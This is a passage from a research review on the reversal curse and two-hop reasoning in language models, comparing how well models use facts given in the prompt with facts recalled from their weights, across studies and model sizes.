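They propose two causes, which they call inconsistency and entanglement. Inconsistency means that the network represents an entity differently when it reads the name than when it predicts it. After training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", the upper layers have learned to produce Mary, but a question that begins with Mary relies on the state that the lower layers form from her name. This resembles Grosse and colleagues' explanation and the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspected in two-hop questions.

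Entanglement means that learning about one entity disturbs the representation of another. Suppose that a layer builds the vectors for two entities, a and b, from the same columns vᵢ of its weight matrix:

a = Σ αᵢvᵢ and b = Σ βᵢvᵢ

The numbers αᵢ and βᵢ say how strongly each name activates each hidden unit. Training changes the columns, not the vectors a and b themselves. With learning rate η and loss L, and with the activations held fixed, one step therefore changes a by

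Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the change that would help a. The second is a change meant for b, and its size depends on the overlap αᵀβ. For example, if α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and αᵀβ is 1, so b's correction is applied to a at half the strength of a's own. The names Tom Smith and Tom Jones would probably activate some of the same units, so training on a fact about one person would shift the representation of the other.

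### Predicting concepts instead of words

To test the two causes, Wang and Sun built networks that remove them. The design follows the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A recognition module turns each name into a vector. A semantic module above it uses the vectors for the source and the relation to predict the vector that the recognition module gives to the target's name. Training favors predictions that are closer to that vector than to the vectors of other entities in the same batch. Mary then has the same kind of representation whether she is the source or the target.

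The table gives the mean reciprocal rank on reversed test facts, averaged over three runs:

| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

All of these networks reverse facts to some extent, but deeper ones do worse. Wang and Sun attribute the decline to entanglement that accumulates from layer to layer. Greater overlap between names also reduces performance, which fell almost to zero in some deeper networks with 20 entities per token.

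Widening the network helped a little. Replacing the last recognition layer with a memory layer, which activates only a few of a very large number of units, helped much more, with about the same number of weights in use. In effect, the memory layer gives each name its own vector again. But the memory layer did not help at all in an ordinary next-token network. Inconsistency therefore prevents a network from reversing facts at all, while entanglement limits how well it reverses them when it can.

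The design depends on information that a language model does not have. The researchers specified where each entity's representation should form in the network, and the memory layer relies on every name belonging to exactly one entity. If the text contained synonyms, the layer would interfere with learning. Real text also contains many concepts that are neither the source nor the target of a simple relation.

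Wang and Sun also used the design for arithmetic facts such as "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z". To store the value of Z, the network has to get from the sum 8 back to Z, which is a kind of reversal. On problems with about 400 to 6,500 such facts, their network, answering from its weights, did better than OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in the prompt and could reason before answering. The small network had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on deductions of exactly this kind.

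### Why simple entities are not enough

Other networks have failed to reverse facts even though each entity was a single token. In the proofs of Zhu, Huang and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues, one likely reason is that the entity vectors are fixed. Suppose, as a simplification that goes beyond Wang and Sun's paper, that a network scores Mary as Tom's wife by applying a matrix R for "wife" to Tom's vector t and comparing the result with Mary's vector m. For "husband" it uses another matrix, R′:

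score of Mary, given Tom = m · (R t)

score of Tom, given Mary = t · (R′ m)

If R′ is the transpose of R, the two scores are equal. A network could learn this relationship between the matrices from other couples. Training on "Tom's wife is Mary" would then raise both scores by changing the vectors t and m. If the vectors are fixed, training can store the fact only by changing R, and that change does not carry over to R′.

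This does not explain the failures of fully trained networks. Zhu, Huang and colleagues also trained 24-layer networks on 140 pairs in both directions, which may have been too few for training to favour a general rule over memorising. But in the reversal set of *Latent learning*, training included 99% of the facts in both directions, and the network still scored near zero on the rest. Wang and Sun trained only on the target of each fact, for three million steps, with strong weight decay and no encoding of word position. Any of these choices could matter, and no experiment has yet varied them one at a time.

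### Four readings of the gap

These measurements bear on four explanations of why a fact in weights supports fewer inferences than a fact in context:

| Reading | What it predicts | Measurement that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| One-way entries: training stores a link from source to target and none back | A forward sentence does nothing for the reverse answer | Networks with one vector per entity reverse facts that they learned in one direction |
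| Intact storage, poor access: the weights hold the whole fact, but the question fails to retrieve it | A better cue or more computation brings out the answer without further training | For the invented president, a sentence in the wrong order has no more influence than his bare name |
| Unbound entities: the network represents an entity differently as source and as target | Forcing one representation makes reversal possible | Some networks with single-token entities still fail |
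| Task-bound encoding: training stores a fact only for the uses that training required | Failures also occur when a new use keeps the trained order | Wang and Sun's networks use facts in a direction that training never required |

One-way entries agree best with what researchers have measured in pretrained language models. Wang and Sun cite the influence estimates and a study by Jun-Yu Ma and others in which editing a fact in one direction failed to update it in the other. Their own success with reversals required a different kind of network, so it does not refute this reading for pretrained models, but it does show that transformers do not inherently store facts one way. Jeon and colleagues similarly prove that in a one-layer masked diffusion model, a small enough training step on the forward statement also lowers the loss on the reverse question. But one-way entries cannot explain why a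 model fails to chain two facts that both run forwards.

The evidence for poor access is strongest for those failures, because back-patching produces answers without changing the weights. The evidence is weaker for reversals. When the prompt lists a name that a fine-tuned model cannot recall, the model can pick it, but it may do so by checking each listed name in the forward direction. The term "intact" is also imprecise, because any model that recalls the forward fact holds information from which someone could compute the reverse. The poor-access explanation is therefore testable only if it specifies which cue should produce the answer.

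Wang and Sun used the idea of unbound entities to arrive at a design that worked, which supports the idea more strongly than explaining a result afterwards would. But a model can answer in both directions without a common representation. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model given masked training gave both answers, although its internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. Binding may therefore matter when a model has to infer a reversal but be unnecessary when it has been trained in both directions.

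Task-bound encoding would explain the widest range of failures, including the codebook symbols that a network could recite but not use, and the facts that Johnston and colleagues' networks had learned only as single questions. But it leaves the mechanism largely open, because a task-bound memory could take the form of one-way entries or unbound entities. The success of oracle retrieval does not help distinguish the four explanations, because all of them allow a network to use a fact once it is back in the prompt.

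## Real-world facts, larger models and the size of the gap

Most of the networks that researchers have trained from scratch or examined internally are far smaller than the models people use, so the failures might disappear with size. But a larger model can answer more reversed or two-hop questions from its weights and still have a wider context–weights gap, because the gap also depends on how well the model does with the facts in its prompt. Suppose that a small model scores 5% from weights and 30% in context, and a larger one scores 20% and 95%. The gap is 25 points for the small model and 75 for the larger one.

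Park and colleagues found this pattern with invented news items. The gap appeared at about 3 billion weights, the size at which the Qwen models could first use the news in their prompt but still learned little from plain fine-tuning.

The gap can also shrink because a model gets worse at using facts in its prompt. Park and colleagues found that, in most of their training runs, fine-tuning on the news at some point lowered a model's accuracy with the same news in its prompt, although longer training often restored it. A researcher who tested the fine-tuned model both with and without the news in its prompt could see a smaller gap and wrongly conclude that the model had become better at using the facts it was trained on. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the facts into the prompt of a copy that they had not fine-tuned.

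### Celebrities and their parents

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for the reversal curse on facts it had learned in pretraining. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their mothers and fathers. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in only 33% of the pairs. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name Cruise when asked for her son.

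The 79% score covers all the parents in the test, but the 33% score covers only those GPT-4 had already named. On these pairs its forward score is 100% by definition, so the gap between the directions is 67 points, not 46. The 33% is also generous, because a question counted as correct if any of ten attempts produced the celebrity. A lower reported score, 28%, is apparently the average over the ten attempts.

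Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text put the parent first. Berglund and colleagues suspect that this order is rarer, which would make the result a case of the reversal curse, but they could not check. The difference in fame could also explain the result, since the forward question names a film star and the reverse question usually names someone obscure. A model that has read little about Mary Lee Pfeiffer may do badly on any question that names her, regardless of which name came first in its training text. Testing pairs of equally famous people would distinguish the two explanations.

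The wording of the test may also have lowered the reverse score. "Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" can have several correct answers, but only the celebrity counted, so Berglund and colleagues allowed ten attempts to compensate. The prompt also told GPT-4 to answer "I don't know" when it did not know, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. To check whether such refusals caused the gap, Berglund and colleagues ran the test on Llama-1 base models, which had not been trained as chat assistants. The Llama-1 models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so refusals cannot explain the whole difference.

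### Reversed questions on models from 2025 and 2026

Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia questions are the closest counterpart to the celebrity test on recent models. GPT-5's scores on direct and reverse questions differed by nine points. GPT-4's gap on the celebrities was 67 points, but the two tests are too different for the smaller gap to count as progress. Calderon and colleagues kept only facts with a single correct answer in each direction, and sometimes added a clue to the reverse question to ensure this. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many answers, so their version also names the director, Paola Cortellesi, which gives the model another way to identify the film.

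The nine-point gap is also a net figure. GPT-5 answered both the direct and the reverse questions correctly for about 65% of the facts it had stored. Its scores of 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones then imply that it failed only the reverse questions for about 18% of these facts, only the direct questions for about 9%, and both for about 8%. Failures in only one direction were therefore common for both kinds of question, but about twice as common for reverse questions.

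Fame affected recall more than the direction of the question did. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all of both (99.5% and 94.5%), but it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages and only 63.3% of those from the rarely visited ones. This supports the suspicion that fame distorted the celebrity test. Reverse questions were still harder when the researchers compared answers of the same type, such as people with people. But they measured the popularity of the page, not of the person or thing named in the question, so obscure names could still account for part of the difference between the two directions.

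The table compares models of different sizes in Google's Gemma 3 family. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model can supply it after the passage that leads up to it. They count it as known if the model also answers two direct and two reverse questions, getting each one right in most of eight attempts. The last column divides the third by the second.

| Weights | Facts stored | Stored and known without written reasoning | Known share of the stored facts |
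|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 14.3% | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 billion | 42.9% | 10.4% | 24% |
| 12 billion | 63.8% | 23.6% | 37% |
| 27 billion | 76.4% | 36.2% | 47% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. They point out that the share of all facts that were stored but not known grew to a peak of 40%. But the larger models also had far more stored facts that they could fail to recall. Among stored facts alone, the known share rose from 6% to 47%, so recall in both directions did improve with size.

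It is less clear whether the gap between the two directions also narrowed. When the small models failed on a fact, they mostly failed in both directions. The larger models most often failed only on the reverse questions, which accounted for 40–50% of the facts they failed on. Reversal errors therefore fell more slowly with model size than other errors did.

Written reasoning narrowed the difference in nine of the thirteen models, including GPT-5, but in none of the Gemma models. Reasoning made the larger Gemma models more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts but less likely to give it consistently. The models that benefited most were both stronger and trained to reason, so the comparison does not show which of the two mattered.

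None of these tests put the fact in the prompt before asking for its reverse. They show how recall from weights changes, but the gap between reversing a real-world fact given in the prompt and reversing one recalled from weights remains unmeasured.

### Invented facts from 350 million to 175 billion weights

For invented facts, Berglund and colleagues did test reversal both from the prompt and from the weights, at several model sizes. The table shows their likelihood comparison and their in-context control for each size. The second column gives the log probability of the right name minus that of a random one, averaged over three runs, so a negative number means the random name was more likely.

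| Weights of GPT-3 | Right name minus random name, from weights | In context, name first | In context, description first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −0.52 | 100% | 96.67% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.57 | 100% | 100% |
| 6.7 billion | −0.77 | 100% | 100% |
| 175 billion | −0.20 | 100% | 100% |

The correct name has no advantage at any model size. The largest model shows the smallest difference, but its three runs range from −0.70 to +0.28, so this is no sign of improvement. The smallest and largest models both scored near 0% on exact match in the reverse direction. In-context scores are 97–100%, so the gap is close to 100 points for both models, even though one is 500 times the size of the other.

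Even the smallest model passes this easy in-context test, so the context score has no room to rise. The gap could have changed only if recall from weights had improved. A harder test, with all the training sentences in the prompt, might have shown larger models scoring higher in context and the gap growing.

Later work has found the same failure in newer models, such as Gemma-3 4B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but each experiment tested only one model size. The comparison across sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, therefore still relies on models released in 2020.

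### Real two-hop questions without shortcuts

A model can sometimes answer a two-hop question without making either hop. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model should recall that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted that year's Games. But it may also answer "United States" because that country often appears in texts about Johansson, or because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

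Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a set of 7,232 questions to exclude both possibilities. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections and dropped every question whose starting entity and answer occurred in the same document, which would rule out the Johansson question. They also gave each model the question with the starting entity removed ("In the year the person was born, …") and discarded any question it still answered correctly. The score is the share of two-hop questions with both single facts known to the model that it answers correctly and immediately, without writing down the bridge entity.

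| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall score is a poor measure of two-hop reasoning in general, because 96% of the questions have a year as their bridge. With equal numbers of country and year questions, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. The country scores come from few questions, mostly about national anthems and country codes, but the gap between the country and year scores is too large to be due to sampling error.

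The models' average score was about three times as high on a set with almost the same mix of questions but no filters against shortcuts. Yang and colleagues also checked an older set of two-hop questions about celebrities and found the starting entity and the answer together in a public training collection for 85% of them.

They tested 41 models, and the open ones had 2 to 123 billion weights. To measure the effect of size, they compared models of the same family on questions for which each model knew both facts, so that a larger model would not benefit from knowing more. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. The larger Mistral and Qwen models were also slightly better than the smaller ones. With chain of thought, accuracy rose much more steeply with size, and GPT-4o reached 92.8% on the full set.

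Chain of thought puts the bridge entity into the context, but the model still has to recall both facts from its weights. The growing difference between answers with and without chain of thought is therefore related to the context–weights gap, but not identical to it. The difference grows because larger models get better at using a bridge entity once it is in the text, but improve only a little when it is not.

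The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. One of the weakest, OLMo 7B, provides the clearest evidence that chaining can arise in pretraining, because its developers published every training text in order. Yang and colleagues tested 557 saved stages of its training on questions whose starting entity and answer never appeared in the same training sequence. For 110 questions, the model knew both facts at some stage and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point, and for 12 of those 13 it had learned the single facts first.

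### The same kinds of chain in the prompt and from memory

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models follow chains of real facts, both when the facts are in the prompt and when they must come from the model's weights. It tested three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with written reasoning switched off. The chains came from Wikidata, a public database, and were one to six facts long. For example, "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" is a two-hop question.

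In the memory test, the prompt contained only the question, and the researchers used only chains for which the model knew each individual fact. In the context test, the prompt stated the facts of the chain, mixed with sixteen decoy chains that used the same relations. The researchers also replaced the real names with invented ones so that the model could not rely on memory.

At two hops, all three models scored 100% in context and between 37% and 64% from memory, a gap of 36 to 63 points. Longer chains were harder in both conditions. From four hops on, no model scored above 12% from memory. Kimi still scored 81% in context at four hops, so its gap was at least 69 points. At six hops its gap fell below 30 points, but only because its in-context score had dropped to 29%.

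The comparison is not data-matched, because the model had only seventeen chains to search in the prompt, whereas its weights hold everything it learned in pretraining. The invented names, however, put the prompt at a disadvantage, since models use unfamiliar words in a long prompt less well, as Lampinen and colleagues also found. A third test, which put the facts in the prompt under their real names, suggests that this disadvantage may be large. The models scored 36–71% at six hops, compared with 4–29% under invented names and 2–6% from memory. But real names also let the model combine the prompt with what it already knows, so the gain could come from memory, from familiar words or from both.

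The memory scores are much higher than the 8% that Yang and colleagues reported for the best models of 2024, but the difference is weak evidence of progress. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata links two non-consecutive entities directly, or in which one entity's name contains a later one. They did not search training texts for documents that mention both ends of a chain. They also used a different mix of relations, and the contrast between countries and years shows how much the mix can affect scores.

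A second test, on random networks of 50 to 60 points, covered fifteen open models with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion weights. The prompt listed the links between points, such as "AB-CD", and the model had to name points a certain number of links away from a given point. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time. A random choice would be right about 14% of the time on the two-link question. The other twelve models followed the same pattern.

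Models with a perfect score on two-hop chains in a prompt fail at two links in a network. Each named relation in a chain leads to one entity, whereas each point in the network has about three neighbours, and the model has to exclude these from its answer as well as follow the links. An in-context score of 100% thus depends on the form of the question, and so does any gap calculated from it. The direct-neighbour questions also involve a simple reversal, because a model that lists all the neighbours of CD has to read "AB-CD" from right to left. The models gave complete lists 71–100% of the time.

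### Why real and invented facts can diverge

GPT-4o scored about 0% on two-hop questions without written reasoning after Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned it on invented facts from separate documents. It scored 84.5% on questions about real facts where the intermediate answer was a country. Model size cannot explain a difference within one model, so the cause must be the facts or how the model learned them.

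A model can fail on reversals even when the names are familiar. Ma and colleagues made up married couples by pairing ordinary first names at random, so the names were common in pretraining text but the marriages were not. A model trained only on the forward sentences still failed on the reversals.

Pretraining text usually states a well-known fact many times and not always in the same order. Suppose that 95% of the sentences linking a star to a parent put the star first, and that the order of each sentence is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n sentences puts the parent first is then

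1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each sentence about a fact independently has a 5% chance of stating it in reverse order, the chance that at least one does is 23% with 5 sentences and 99.4% with 100. A single reversed sentence may not be enough for the model to learn the answer, but a famous fact will have several. Berglund and colleagues make the same point without the numbers, and add that many facts are mentioned only a few times, so some will still never appear in reverse order.

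A larger model may answer more reversed questions without being any better at working out a reversal. The larger Gemma models had stored many facts that the smaller ones had not, and a larger model may likewise learn the few parent-first sentences that a smaller one missed. Invented facts that occur in only one order remove this source of improvement, and results on them stay flat as model size increases.

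For two-hop questions, the corresponding source is text that already uses the facts together. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested its effect in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by extending Allen-Zhu and Li's artificial biographies. They gave each of 100,000 invented people a friend and an enemy. The training text described everyone's own attributes, but it included two-hop statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for only one group. Everyone in that group had a friend and an enemy from within it. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on questions about three-quarters of this group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the people without two-hop statements.

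They tried nine ways of writing the additional training text, eight of which are in the table in groups. "Triples" are bare records of a source, a relation and a target. Each cell gives two-hop accuracy for a GPT-2-style network:

| Additional training text | People with two-hop statements | People without |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop statements that name the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |
| Two-hop sentences that leave it out | 54% | 1% |
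| Two-hop triples that leave it out | 71% | 1% |
| Combinations of both kinds | 68–76% | 1% |

No format helped the network answer two-hop questions about people who had been left out of the two-hop text. In some runs the network had forgotten many single facts about these people, which could explain the failure. But a Llama-style network trained on triples without the bridge entity still recalled 99% of the single facts about them and answered only 1% of the two-hop questions correctly.

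The successes in the middle column may involve little reasoning. The training text could have stated the two-hop facts used in the test. If so, fine-tuning only taught the network to give them as answers. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the network learned associations tied to particular people instead of a reusable way of combining facts.

The first row also shows that statements naming the bridge entity did not help by themselves. When a statement names the friend, the network can read the name there and does not have to find it internally, as in the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues describe. If the same holds for large models, they would learn less about chaining from an ordinary biography that names both the friend and the birthday than its content suggests.

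Without additional text, networks with 124, 354 and 774 million weights all scored 1% on two-hop questions about the people in the second group, although they recalled 93–94% of the single facts. Karmim and colleagues argue that no number of weights can replace a missing training signal. Their largest network is too small to establish that, and the looped networks of Zhang and colleagues chained unpractised facts after a change in design. Karmim and colleagues also leave open whether long natural documents that mention related facts near each other could serve the same purpose as two-hop statements.

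Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined, which would explain why countries work so much better than years as bridges. For example, a text about a university may well mention its country's institutions, but few texts identify a Nobel laureate by someone else's year of birth. In Mistral 7B, an internal state representing the bridge entity also appeared more often when the bridge was a country. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it, because nobody varied how often the training text combined such facts.

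### Where the evidence by size is missing

The table lists the evidence that compares models of different sizes. The last column concerns the gap itself.

| Facts | Inference | Models | Answers from weights, as size grows | Context–weights gap, as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Reversal | GPT-3, 350 million to 175 billion weights (Berglund and colleagues) | Flat, near 0% | Flat, near 100 points |
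| Real | Reversal | Gemma 3, 1 to 27 billion (Calderon and colleagues) | More facts known in both directions | Not measured |
| Invented | Two-hop | GPT-2 design, 124 to 774 million (Karmim and colleagues) | Flat, about 1% | Not measured |
| Real | Two-hop | Four model families (Yang and colleagues) | Slight improvement | Not measured |
| Invented | Syllogism | Two sizes of Gemini 1.5 Flash (Lampinen and colleagues) | No clear trend from two sizes | Context ahead only in the larger model on some tests |
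| Real | Syllogism | None | Not measured | Not measured |
| Invented | Applying a news item | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 to 32 billion (Park and colleagues) | Poor after plain fine-tuning | Widens at about 3 billion |

Detkov and colleagues report the gap on real two-hop questions for three large models, but not for a series of sizes within one family. In studies that follow the gap across sizes, it stays the same or grows, but the rows that could show it shrinking for real facts are empty.

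An experiment on a current family of open models could fill the cells for invented facts. Researchers would write several hundred reversible facts, two-hop chains and syllogisms, state each fact in one order only, and put the facts of a chain in separate documents. They would fine-tune a copy of each model size until it recalled, say, 95% of the facts in the trained direction, so that a larger model couldn't score better just by recalling more. A second copy, without fine-tuning, would get the whole training set in its prompt. Both copies would answer the same questions without written reasoning, and the researchers would score both exact answers and probabilities. With 500 reversed questions, the measured score for a model with a true score of 5% would be within about two points of that in most runs, which is precise enough to detect a small departure from zero.

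Testing models on real facts requires a family such as OLMo, whose training text is public. Researchers could count the sentences that state each fact in each order and the documents that mention both ends of a chain. They could then test models of several sizes, trained on the same text, on facts stated in only one order and on chains whose ends never appear in the same document, with and without those facts in the prompt. If the larger models improved only on facts stated in both orders, they would have learned more of the text. Improving on facts stated in only one order would mean that they had become better at reversing what they know.
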